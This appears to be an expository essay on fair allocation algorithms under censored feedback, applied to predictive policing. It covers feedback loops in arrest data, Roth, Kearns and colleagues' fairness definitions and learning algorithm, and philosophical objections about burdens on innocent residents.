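# Aaron Roth and Coauthors on Fair Allocation, Censored Feedback and Predictive Policing

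## Why arrest data can mislead the system that sends out patrols

Predictive policing uses past crime data to decide where police should patrol or whom they should watch. Person-based systems produce lists of people, such as the "heat list" of about 400 names that Chicago's police once kept. Place-based systems, the kind discussed here, produce maps that departments use to divide officers among districts or street blocks. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) dates the term's rise to the late 2000s, when Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. The best-known commercial product, PredPol, grew out of academic research and uses mathematics from seismology. Its model gives each area a background rate of crime. Each recorded incident raises the expected rate there by an amount that fades over time, as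 an earthquake temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks.

A system that sends out patrols learns from police records, which depend on where the police were. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018), by Hadi Elzayn, Shahin Jabbari, Christopher Jung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, including Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns, studies this problem mathematically. An allocator divides a fixed number of units of a resource among groups, aiming to reach as many as possible of the people it wants to reach, called candidates. In the policing example, the units are officers, the groups are districts and the candidates are offenders. In lending, the units are loans and the candidates are creditworthy applicants. The division should also be fair, meaning that a candidate's chance of being reached should hardly depend on their group. The paper acknowledges that police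 have aims other than catching offenders, such as preventing crime, but sets them aside for simplicity.

The allocator receives censored feedback, meaning that it observes only the candidates it reached and may not learn how many there were. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Suppose that each police officer catches one offender a day as long as any remain. If ten officers are sent to a district and make six arrests, the district had six offenders that day. If they make ten arrests, it had at least ten, and the police cannot tell from the record whether it had ten or fifty.

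Missing observations do more harm when they are concentrated in the places where the allocator sent little than when they are spread evenly. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily in the past. Officers have logged more incidents there, so the software assigns it a higher crime rate and marks it on the next day's map. More officers go there and find more crime, which widens the gap between the two districts' counts and leads the software to direct even more patrols there. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded, so it can't correct the estimate. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it uses to make its next decisions. Incidents that officers discover on patrol drive the loop directly, while residents can report incidents by phone whether or not a patrol is nearby.

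### The Oakland simulation

Checking police records for this kind of distortion requires a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. For drug offences, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, varying mainly with population density, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

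Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the city. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal across racial groups. Skewed records produced this disparity without a feedback loop. To add the loop, they raised the number of crimes observed in each targeted place by 20% and included the extra incidents in the data for the next day's forecast. Predicted crime in the targeted places then rose steadily relative to predicted crime elsewhere.

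The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the drift but not much about its speed in a real city. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that drug crime was simply the offence for which an outside measure existed. Lum added that the loop does not depend on the survey estimates, because even records that start out representative stop being so once the algorithm steers the patrols. This second answer is stronger because it attributes the loop to the procedure rather than to Oakland, and one can try to prove a claim about a procedure.

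### An urn that never learns

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* for a department with one officer and two areas. Their model is an urn of red and black balls. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to area A if it is red or area B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The department thus uses the mix of colours both to estimate where crime happens and to decide where to patrol.

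Suppose a visit turns up a crime with the same probability in both areas, so that an even split is correct. The urn settles on a split that depends on chance and the starting data. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split is equally likely. If it starts with sixty red and forty black, area A will end up with about 60% of the patrols, give or take about five percentage points, however long patrols continue.

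Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them. In the urn, B's share instead approaches 100% in the long run, with probability 1, from any starting mix that holds both colours. Each colour grows in proportion to its own number, like money in two savings accounts paying 10% and 11% interest, so B's balls eventually make up almost the whole. On the urn's average course from an even start, A's count would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B held nine tenths of the balls, so no police force will see that limit.

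The drift is fast enough to matter when the gap between the areas' incident rates is wider and old data is discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, where the Lum and Isaac data imply 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each round. Allocating patrols in proportion to incidents would send 56.7% of them to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days that area's share moved towards 100%.

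Their correction discards some records. After discovering a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, an incident found in A then has a 10% chance of entering the data, and an incident found in B has a 90% chance. Let *x* be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates in A and B. New red balls are added at the rate *x* · λ_A · (1 − *x*) and new black balls at the rate (1 − *x*) · λ_B · *x*. Both rates include the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so red and black balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, as they should be. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

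In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urns settled near the true ratios. PredPol did too once the same filter screened its inputs, though its forecasts stayed noisy. However, with patrols split 90–10 and equal crime rates, the filter discards 82% of what officers find. Elzayn and colleagues instead use a learning algorithm that keeps every observation and accounts for the censoring.

### Arrests or residents' reports

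The feedback argument assumes that the system uses data on crimes officers discover. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, object that most place-based systems work from "crimes predominantly reported to the police by the public", such as burglary and robbery. Any feedback from these reports would send patrols to places where residents are asking for them. The philosopher Duncan Purves, who quotes this passage in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, concludes that the feedback objection is inconclusive. Purves gives the example of car theft, which the owner usually discovers after the thief has left, so the thief's race cannot affect the decision to call the police.

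Brantingham, whose research led to PredPol, also reported field data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map from the algorithm or one from a human analyst. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. About twice as many arrests took place in the areas the algorithm marked as in those the analysts marked, but arrests per crime were no higher. The trial can help show whether the software does worse than analysts, but not whether arrests were skewed under both, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Switching maps from day to day is also a poor way to detect a feedback loop that builds up over months. Brantingham and colleagues add that pessimism may be warranted for systems that forecast arrests or discretionary offences.

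It is hard to establish how many deployed systems use arrest data. Elzayn and colleagues note that the software is often proprietary and that its training data are unclear. One vendor, SoundThinking, states in *Smarter Patrol Starts Here* that its ResourceRouter models only crime types that the community typically calls in.

Ensign and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered that reports weaken the loop without removing it. They let residents' reports add balls for both areas every day, whichever one the officer visited, and solved for the new long-run split. It still misses the true ratio whenever discovered crime has any weight and the areas' crime rates differ. With the 10% and 11% areas and equal weight on reports and discoveries, their formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 52.4% and with 100% when there are no reports. On these assumptions, a steady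 supply of residents' reports nearly eliminates the error.

This result depends on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but they do not. Purves cites a survey in which 78% of white Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, against 54% of African Americans. A system that relies on calls would then send too few patrols to some Black neighbourhoods, the reverse of the error in Oakland. Brantingham and colleagues are right that using reports changes the problem, but it replaces the feedback loop with a bias that more data of the same kind will not remove.

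### Baltimore, and the position in 2026

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the software with what departments would do without it, which neither the urn nor the Oakland study does. They replayed Baltimore's recorded crimes over 300 days from January 2019 and compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever crimes have been densest. One version used the past month's records and the other a longer history. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, and each day's detections fed the next day's allocation. They ran 20 simulations for each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and either no residents' reports or a 40% chance that residents report a crime.

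Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its allocation across neighbourhoods grew more unequal over time in all eight settings. Hot spots policing with the longer history grew more unequal in only three, and by the last day it was the most accurate method in six. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records, and mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes.

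The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it cannot show how far any of these allocations was from the true distribution of crime. The loop is hard to blame on one product, since simple density maps also produced it.

Place-based prediction has lost support in the United States and gained official backing in Britain. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the R Street Institute reports that a randomized trial of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined forecasts made by Geolitica, formerly PredPol, for Plainfield, New Jersey, where officials said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. In August 2025 the UK government announced an AI-supported map to predict crime across England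 and Wales, due by 2030.

### A method from the stock market

The Pennsylvania group's method for learning from censored counts comes from finance. Dark pools are stock exchanges that reveal little about the orders waiting on them. Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues (2009), in *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*, consider a trader who must sell a given number of shares for a client each day and can split them among several dark pools. If the trader sends 500 shares to one pool and 300 sell, demand there was 300, but if all 500 sell, the trader learns only that demand was at least 500. The policing problem has the same structure, with officers in place of shares, districts in place of pools and offenders in place of buyers, assuming that every officer finds an offender while any remain.

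For each venue, their algorithm estimates the probability that demand reaches one share, two shares, and so on. Each day it places shares one at a time, each where the estimated chance of a sale is highest, then updates the estimates from that day's sales. The updating rule is a version of the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use when patients leave a study before its end. When all the shares sent to a venue sell, the rule treats their number as a minimum for demand, whereas the urn model treats every count as complete.

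To keep the trader exploring, the algorithm assumes that the first share beyond the range the data cover well has the same chance of selling as the last share inside it, so a few slow days cannot rule out a venue permanently. Ganchev and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes close to the best possible allocation in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of venues and shares. Elzayn and colleagues kept the censored counts and the share-by-share allocation, and added a fairness requirement, which traders don't face because they don't have to treat venues equally.

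## What makes an allocation fair

A police force or bank that neglects a group of people may wrong them, so it needs a rule for how much difference in treatment to allow. Elzayn and colleagues base theirs on equality of opportunity, a standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed for systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people. In lending, it requires a bank to approve the same share of the people who would repay in every group:

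Pr(approved | would repay, group 1) = Pr(approved | would repay, group 2)

Hardt and colleagues contrast equality of opportunity with demographic parity, under which the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group. A bank could satisfy parity by approving reliable applicants in one group and unreliable ones in another, as long as the approval rates matched. Parity can also rule out perfect decisions, because if a larger share of one group would repay, a bank that lent to everyone who would repay and no one else would violate it. Equality of opportunity allows perfect decisions and doesn't restrict how the bank treats people who would default. Their stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default.

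### The discovery probability

A bank decides on one applicant at a time, whereas a police chief decides only how many officers each district gets. Elzayn and colleagues therefore need a measure of a candidate's chances that depends on the size of the allocation. Suppose the allocator sends *v* units to a group that has *c* candidates that day, and the units find disc(*v*, *c*) of them. The share found is disc(*v*, *c*)/*c*. The number of candidates varies from day to day, so they average this share over the group's candidate distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number. The result is the group's discovery probability:

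*f* = E[disc(*v*, *c*) / *c*]

An allocation is α-fair if the discovery probabilities of any two groups differ by at most α. With α = 0 they must be equal, and with α = 1 there is no constraint. With α = 0.05, if offenders in one district face a 30% chance of arrest, those in any other district must face a chance between 25% and 35%.

The definition applies whether or not candidates want the resource. To show this, Elzayn and colleagues describe a company that advertises for machine-learning programmers on a social media platform. The platform charges for each showing of the advert, so a fixed budget buys a fixed number of showings to divide among demographic groups. The platform may be better at identifying programmers in some groups than in others. A fair division gives programmers in every group the same chance of seeing the advert. Seeing the advert is an opportunity, whereas being caught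 by the police leads to punishment, but in both cases people in the same position can complain if their chances depend on their group.

Roth described a general method for writing such definitions at a Brookings event, recorded in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020). The method is to identify the kind of mistake that causes harm in a given setting, then require that those mistakes not fall disproportionately on one group. Kearns applied it to loans, where the harmful mistake is rejecting someone who would have repaid. A lender could require the rate of this mistake to be identical in two groups, or to differ by no more than 1% or 5%. Kearns called this tolerance a "knob", and α plays the same role.

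In policing, people can reasonably disagree about which mistake a definition of fairness should address. Failing to catch an offender harms the offender's next victim, and stopping an innocent person harms that person. Equal discovery probabilities make offenders in each group equally likely to be missed, but they don't limit how unevenly wrongful stops are distributed. Roth told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, about a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled African Americans as high-risk more often than white people. Its maker replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, and researchers later proved that the two standards conflict. Kearns added that such definitions protect groups on average but guarantee nothing to any individual.

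### What officers find

Calculating a discovery probability requires an assumption about how many candidates a given number of units will find. Elzayn and colleagues call this assumption a discovery model and study two extremes. In the precision model, each unit finds a candidate as long as any remain, so disc(*v*, *c*) = min(*v*, *c*), the smaller of the two numbers. In the random model, units go to group members at random. If the group has *m* members, each has a *v*/*m* chance of receiving a unit, so *f* = *v*/*m* however many candidates there are. Real police who stop and search pedestrians fall somewhere between the precision model, in which officers always know who is carrying contraband, and the random model, in which they have no idea.

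In a simple example, districts A and B have 1,000 residents each. Every day A has 40 offenders and B has 10, and the department has 30 officers who each make one stop. In the precision model, the fair division is 24 officers for A and 6 for B, which gives offenders in both districts a 60% chance of arrest (24/40 and 6/10). All 30 officers make an arrest, but they would also do so if they all went to A, so a department that cared only about arrests would have no reason to patrol B. In the random model, the fair division is 15 officers for each district, which gives every offender a 1.5% chance of arrest. The force then averages less than one arrest a day.

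Suppose the department sends 24 officers to A and 6 to B because it believes its officers are precise, but their stops are actually random. Everyone in A, innocent or not, has a 2.4% chance of being stopped that day, compared with 0.6% in B. About 29 of the 30 people the officers stop are innocent.

This example also shows a weakness in measuring unfairness as a difference between rates. A's residents are four times as likely as B's to face a stop, but the gap is only 1.8 percentage points, so the allocation is α-fair at α = 0.02. At α = 0.05 the department could send everyone to A. When officers are few and stops are random, α has to be very small to constrain anything. A limit on the ratio would be stricter here. Hardt and colleagues mention a test of that kind, based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature, which compares one group's rate with 80% of the other's; in this example, B's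 rate is 25% of A's.

### Other ways to divide the officers

Ensign and colleagues, who modelled patrols as draws from an urn, want each area's share of the police to equal its share of the crime. This gives A 24 officers and B 6, the same split as the precision model. They reason that if a department had exactly enough officers to stop all the crime, dividing them this way would stop all of it.

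That is true only if crime stays constant from day to day. Let district X have 1 crime on half the days and 9 on the others, and let district Y have 5 every day, with a different offender for each crime. Both average 5 crimes a day, so dividing ten officers in proportion to crime gives each district five. Y's five catch every offender. X's five catch the one offender on quiet days and five of the nine on busy days, an average of 3 out of 5. Policing in proportion to crime can therefore leave offenders with unequal chances of arrest, even when officers are perfectly precise.

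Dividing officers by population is fair in the random model, where only *v*/*m* matters. With precise officers, like demographic parity, it wrongly ignores how many candidates each group has. Sending 15 officers each to A and B would catch all of B's offenders, with five officers left over, but only 37.5% of A's.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, keep the aim of equal chances but calculate them differently. They derive their measure for houses that need generators after a storm, and the same steps work for arrests in the precision model. Pick a resident at random from a district of *K* people. On a day with *c* offenders, the chance that this resident is one of them is *c*/*K*. Averaged over all days, it is E[*c*]/*K*. The chance that the resident both offends and faces arrest is E[min(*v*, *c*)]/*K*. Dividing this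 by the chance of offending cancels *K* and gives an offender's chance of arrest:

E[min(*v*, *c*)] / E[*c*]

This per-person chance equals the discovery probability in A and B, where the numbers never change, but not in X. With one officer in each district, the officer in X catches the only offender on a quiet day and one of nine on a busy day, so the discovery probability is (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 0.56. In Y it is 1/5, or 0.2. The per-person chance is 0.2 in both X and Y, because over ten days each district has 50 offenders and its officer arrests 10 of them.

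The difference arises because the discovery probability gives every day the same weight, so the lone offender on a quiet day in X counts as much as all nine on a busy day. The per-person chance equals the discovery probability plus a correction, which is the covariance between *c* and the share found, divided by E[*c*]. In the precision model, the share found never rises as the number of offenders grows, so the correction is never positive. The discovery probability therefore tends to overstate an offender's chance of being found in districts where the number of offenders varies widely from day to day.

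Donahue and Kleinberg consider their measure more natural, and it also fits the aim of equal chances better. A department that equalised discovery probabilities would move officers from X to Y, even though offenders in both already face the same risk.

Another difficulty with the discovery probability is that the share found is 0/0 on a day with no candidates. Elzayn and colleagues give no rule for such days, and the choice of rule can determine which group appears worse off. In Donahue and Kleinberg's storm example, each week there is a 40% chance that 2 houses lose power in the calmer village and a 70% chance that 3 do in the stormier one. If each village has one generator and weeks without outages are left out, the calmer village does better, with a discovery probability of 1/2 against 1/3. Counting those weeks as zero puts the stormier village ahead, with 0.23 against 0.20. The per-person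 chance needs no such rule. The problem hardly matters for a police district with dozens of crimes a day, but it would for a rare offence or a single street block.

### The burden on innocent residents

All of these measures of a candidate's chances leave out people who have done nothing wrong. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, Duncan Purves argues that policing can treat such people unfairly even when its forecasts are accurate. For the sake of argument, Purves grants that the police are legitimate, that departments use the software in good faith and that officers do not abuse residents. The argument has three premises:

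1. Residents of the areas that forecasts mark as high-risk have more encounters with police, and each encounter exposes innocent people to the risk of a mistaken search or arrest, or of physical harm.
2. Where the marked areas are mostly Black, innocent Black residents bear more of this risk than other innocent people.
3. Justice requires the burdens of law enforcement to fall roughly equally on innocent people of every race, even if an unequal division would prevent more crime.

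If all three premises hold, removing bias from the data is not enough to make predictive policing fair. Critics of racial profiling already rely on the premise about justice when they object to race-based traffic stops, whether or not the stops reduce crime.

One reply is that the people who bear the burden also gain the most from less crime. The philosopher David Boonin makes this point about racial profiling. Black Americans made up 13.3% of the US population in 2015 but 52.3% of the homicide victims whose race the FBI recorded. If extra patrols prevent killings, the residents who put up with the patrols may gain more than they lose.

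Purves answers that a benefit cannot justify a burden if the person it would help has validly refused it. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who imagines an attacker sawing through the cable of a lift. A bystander could save the passenger by shooting the attacker, but the passenger is committed to nonviolence and refuses. The bystander then can't cite the passenger's safety as a reason to shoot. If five people are in the lift and one accepts help, saving that one may be reason enough. But when a rescue also endangers other innocent people, the benefits to those who accept must greatly outweigh the harm. Purves applies this to patrols and concludes that police attention "must be welcome to be fair".

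A refusal counts only if it is reasonable. Purves argues that many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse, including the record of police violence and a duty to protect young relatives, who face the most of it. Purves does not say how many refusals would make a programme unfair, and knows of no survey about predictive policing. Purves does cite a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did, and 19% wanted less. If only that 19% refuse, most of the benefits still count, and Boonin's reply still largely holds. However, the poll did not ask about patrols directed by software, and support for the present level of policing is not consent to more. Consultation may not settle the matter either. Yen and Hung, writing on predictive policing in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023, warn that giving all stakeholders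 an equal part is not enough if one ignores the power structures among them.

Elzayn and colleagues call their definition "minimal" and acknowledge that one might also want to constrain the treatment of non-candidates. Omitting that constraint does no harm with respect to stops in either of their discovery models. Precise officers never stop an innocent person, and when stops are random, a fair allocation gives everyone the same chance of being stopped. The omission does matter in real policing, which falls between these extremes.

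Suppose half the officers in each district are precise and the other half stop people at random. Sending 24 officers to district A and 6 to district B gives offenders nearly equal chances of arrest, about 0.31 and 0.30. But A has 12 officers making random stops and B has 3, so an innocent resident's chance of a stop is 1.2% in A and 0.3% in B. This allocation is α-fair at α = 0.01, but Purves's complaint still applies to it.

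Equalized odds would rule it out, but the department could not satisfy that standard exactly by moving officers between districts. Equal treatment of innocent residents requires the same number of officers in each district, while equal treatment of offenders requires about four times as many in A. Only more accurate stops would ease the conflict. Hardt and colleagues see this pressure to improve accuracy as an advantage, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged groups to the decision-maker, who can improve them.

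Equal stop rates would still not guarantee equal harm, since a stop might end in a warning in one district and a night in jail in another. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. One has to examine its harms in the context of the organisation and politics around it.

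### When officers search better in one district

Elzayn and colleagues also assume that the same discovery model holds in every group, though they doubt that it does. Officers might be nearly precise in one district and close to random in another, perhaps because they know the first district better.

In the two-district example, suppose officers stop only offenders in A but stop people at random in B. Sending 24 officers to A and 6 to B then gives offenders a 60% chance of arrest in A and a 0.6% chance in B. To make these chances nearly equal, the department would have to send 1 officer to A and 29 to B, which would give chances of 2.5% and 2.9%. Total arrests would fall from about 24 a day to just over one, and nearly all of the 29 people stopped in B each day would be innocent. Strict equality would therefore send most officers to the district where they are worse at identifying offenders.

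The department might not notice that its officers perform differently. Six officers stopping people at random in B would make an arrest about once every 17 days. If the department believed these officers were precise, it would take each day without an arrest as a day without crime and move almost all of them to A. It could discover the error from a record of the stops that led to no arrest, but not from arrest counts alone.

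## Learning a fair allocation from arrests alone

If a department knew the distribution of the number of offenders in each district, it could calculate the best α-fair allocation exactly under the precision model, in which every officer makes an arrest as long as any offender remains. Real departments have to estimate those distributions from their own arrests. Elzayn and colleagues prove that they cannot do so reliably without either sending very large numbers of officers to districts or making assumptions about the distributions.

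### When the department knows the distributions

Leave fairness aside at first. If a district already has *v* officers, one more makes an arrest only on days with at least *v* + 1 offenders. The expected gain from that officer is therefore a tail probability:

T(*v* + 1) = Pr[*c* ≥ *v* + 1]

As in the dark pool method, the department places each officer where this chance is highest. The chance never rises as a district gets more officers, so the department never has to undo an earlier placement. Ganchev and colleagues proved that this greedy rule is optimal for their stock trader. Elzayn and colleagues mistakenly print the rule with T(*v* + 1) − T(*v*) in place of T(*v* + 1). That version would prefer a district where the chance of another arrest stays at 10% to one where it falls from 90% to 80%. Their Lemma 5 shows that *v* officers make T(1) + … + T(*v*) arrests on average, so the next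 officer adds T(*v* + 1).

In the earlier example, district X has 1 offender on half the days and 9 on the others, and district Y has 5 every day. With six officers, the greedy rule sends five to Y and one to X, and all six make an arrest every day. But the discovery probability is then 1 in Y and only 0.56 in X.

To add fairness, Elzayn and colleagues use Algorithm 1, which tries each district as the one with the highest discovery probability, with each possible number of officers there. Each trial fixes the highest discovery probability *f*, so the probabilities in all other districts must lie between *f* − α and *f*. These limits give each district a minimum and a maximum number of officers. The algorithm assigns the minimums and drops the trial if they add up to more officers than the department has. Otherwise, it places the remaining officers by the greedy rule without exceeding any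 maximum. After all the trials, it returns the allocation with the most expected arrests.

With α = 0.1, one trial gives Y four officers and a discovery probability of 0.8. X would then need a probability of at least 0.7, which takes four officers, but only two of the six are left, so the trial fails. Another trial gives X three officers and a discovery probability of 0.67. Y's probability must then be between 0.57 and 0.67, and three officers put it at 0.6. This allocation uses all six officers and produces an average of five arrests a day, more than any other fair allocation. By Theorem 1 in the paper, the search always finds the best α-fair allocation. With 21 districts and 500 officers, it needs only 10,521 trials.

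### Why arrest counts are not enough

A department that does not know the districts' crime distributions could send all its officers to each district in turn until it had learned them, then run Algorithm 1. Elzayn and colleagues call this unreasonable because it leaves most of the city unpoliced for long stretches. They prove in Theorem 2 that a department must do something close to this if it makes no assumptions about the distributions.

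The proof constructs two distributions that produce the same arrest records unless the department sends a huge number of officers. Suppose a district has 1,000 people and the tolerance is α = 0.0001. On 80% of days, the two versions of the district behave the same way, with at most 498 offenders. On the other 20%, one version has 499 offenders and the other has 1,000. If the department sends 499 officers or fewer, all of them make an arrest on those days in both versions, so the records match. But even a single officer's discovery probability differs between the versions by slightly more than 0.0002, or twice α, so another district's discovery probability can't be within α of both. To tell the versions apart, the department must send 500 officers, equal to half the population, and keep doing so until a day when the versions differ.

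Theorem 2 applies only when α is below 1/(2*m*\*), where *m*\* is the population of the largest district. For a district of 50,000 people the limit is 0.00001, far stricter than any department would choose. The limit is so low because the theorem must cover every allocation, including one officer per district. With 499 officers in the example, the two discovery probabilities differ by 0.1.

The obstacle therefore remains at realistic tolerances. Let *p* be the probability that offenders outnumber the largest deployment the department has tried. On days when they do, every officer makes an arrest, and the share of offenders found could be almost all or almost none. The discovery probability therefore stays uncertain by up to about *p*. Say the department has never sent more than 20 officers to a district that has more than 20 offenders on 30% of days. On those days, 20 officers find 95% of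 the offenders if there are 21, but only 4% if there are 500. The discovery probability differs by 0.27 between these two cases, so the department can't guarantee fairness at any α below about 0.14. However, half the population is a worst case. If the department knew that a district never had more than 100 offenders a day, 100 officers would reveal the full count.

Ganchev and colleagues needed no assumption about the shape of demand because their trader only wants to sell shares. A trader who sends 400 shares to a venue sells all of them whether the venue could have taken 500 or 1,000. But a fair allocator needs to know the number of candidates, because that number is the denominator of the discovery probability.

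### Assuming a Poisson distribution

Elzayn and colleagues get round the obstacle by assuming that each district's daily number of offenders follows a Poisson distribution. This is the distribution of a count of events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. Its mean, λ, determines the probability of every count:

Pr[*c* offenders] = λ^*c* · e^(−λ) / *c*!

Since one number fixes the whole curve, days with few offenders carry information about days with many. Their learning method, Algorithm 2, works as follows:

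1. On the first day, divide the officers equally among the districts.
2. At the end of each day, record how many officers went to each district and how many arrests they made.
3. For each district, find the value of λ, within a range set in advance, that makes its whole record most probable. A day with fewer arrests than officers counts with the Poisson probability of exactly that number. A day on which every officer made an arrest counts with the probability of at least that number.
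4. Run Algorithm 1 on the estimated distributions and use the result the next day.
5. If that result leaves any district without officers, repeat the previous day's allocation instead.

The last rule prevents a district from dropping out of the data. A few quiet days early on could lead to a low estimate and no officers for that district. Without officers there would be no new arrests to correct the estimate, and it might stay wrong forever. Repeating the previous allocation keeps some officers in every district, provided the department has at least one for each.

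Suppose two districts, East and West, have one officer each. East's officer makes an arrest on 90% of days and West's on 99%, so West has 10% more arrests. An officer makes no arrest only on days with no offenders, which have probability e^(−λ), where λ is the district's mean number of offenders per day. Solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.90 gives a mean of 2.3 for East, and solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.99 gives 4.6 for West. The algorithm can therefore infer that West has twice as much crime, even though neither district ever records more than one arrest in a day.

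The estimate for West depends on a few empty days. It is 4.6 if one day in a hundred is empty and 3.9 if two are. If none are, higher values of λ always fit better, so the estimate is the highest value permitted.

The inference also depends heavily on the Poisson assumption. Suppose East has no crime on 10% of days and 20 crimes, each by a different offender, on the other 90%. Its officer still makes an arrest on 90% of days, so the estimate is still 2.3, although the true mean is 18. The model implies that on days with crime, one officer finds an average of 53% of the offenders, but the true figure is 5%. More days of data with one officer would not correct the estimate, and would make the department more confident in it.

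Varying the deployment would expose the error. If the department sent five officers to East, all five would make an arrest on 90% of days, and the Poisson estimate from those days would be about 7.0. An estimate that rises with the number of officers is a sign that the distribution has the wrong shape, or that the officers' presence changes the crime rate. Algorithm 2 does not check for this. The proof also works for other smooth families of distributions with one unknown number, but the department has to choose the right family. Elzayn and colleagues justify their choice with crime records from Philadelphia.

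### What the algorithm guarantees

Theorem 3 states how close Algorithm 2 comes to the best fair allocation. Let D be the largest error in any district's estimated distribution, measured by total variation distance, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let G be the number of districts and V the number of officers. After enough days, with high probability:

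- each estimated mean is within a chosen margin of the true one;
- the allocation is (α + 4D)-fair;
- its expected arrests fall short of those of the best (α − 4D)-fair allocation by at most 4DGV.

As days pass, D shrinks towards zero and the allocation approaches the best α-fair one.

Each day's allocation depends on earlier arrests, so the observations are not independent, which makes the proof difficult. Elzayn and colleagues compare the average log-likelihood of the record, which measures how well a given λ explains it, with its expected value if the true λ generated the arrests. However the department uses past arrests to choose an allocation, the difference each day contributes has mean zero. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and by Azuma's inequality, a standard result, large deviations are very unlikely. The average log-likelihood therefore settles near its expected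 value for every λ.

That expected value peaks only at the true λ. Two Poisson distributions with different means give different probabilities to the possible arrest counts even when only one officer is present, as East and West show. The λ that best fits the record must therefore end up close to the true one. The urn model of Ensign and colleagues lacks this property, because a day's patrols change its estimate even when crime is equal everywhere.

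How long this takes depends on how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls from its peak, and the theorem doesn't give a number of days. When there are few officers, the expected log-likelihood can be nearly flat. In a district that averages 20 crimes a day, a lone officer would have a day without an arrest about once in 1.3 million years, so no police force could use that officer's arrests to tell the district from one that averages 25.

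The bound on lost arrests is also very loose. With 21 districts and 500 officers, 4DGV is 42,000 × D, so D must be below about 0.00024 to guarantee a loss of fewer than 10 arrests a day. In a district that averages 25 crimes a day, this requires estimating the mean to within about 0.003. A simple average of complete daily counts would need more than 7,000 years of data to have a standard error that small.

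Part of this looseness is easy to remove. The proof allows for an error from all 500 officers in each of the 21 districts, but the districts share those 500 officers. Counting each officer once reduces the bound to 4DV, so a D below 0.005 is enough. The same calculation then gives about 17 years. In the Philadelphia test, the algorithm settled much sooner than the theory guarantees.

Theorem 3 covers only the allocation at the end of learning. Until then, each day's allocation is fair only according to that day's estimates, which may be far off. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, including Roth, 2019) sets a stricter requirement for decisions about individuals, such as loans, under the same kind of censored feedback. Except with a small probability of failure, the lender must treat two groups almost equally in every round,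 judged by the true distribution rather than the data so far.

Their solution is to accept everyone at first. This is fair because everyone who would default gets a loan, whichever group they belong to, and it gives the lender complete data. The lender then uses only rules that look fair on those data. For 10,000 applicants, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the lender accepts the first 100 or so, makes about 100 more mistakes overall than the best fair rule, and keeps the gap between the groups within about 0.1 of its target. Bechavod and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a fundamentally better trade-off. To halve the permitted gap, a lender has to make about four times as many extra mistakes. A police department can't copy the opening phase because it doesn't have enough officers to catch every offender in every district. It could be equally fair by sending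 no officers anywhere, but then it would learn nothing about crime in any district.

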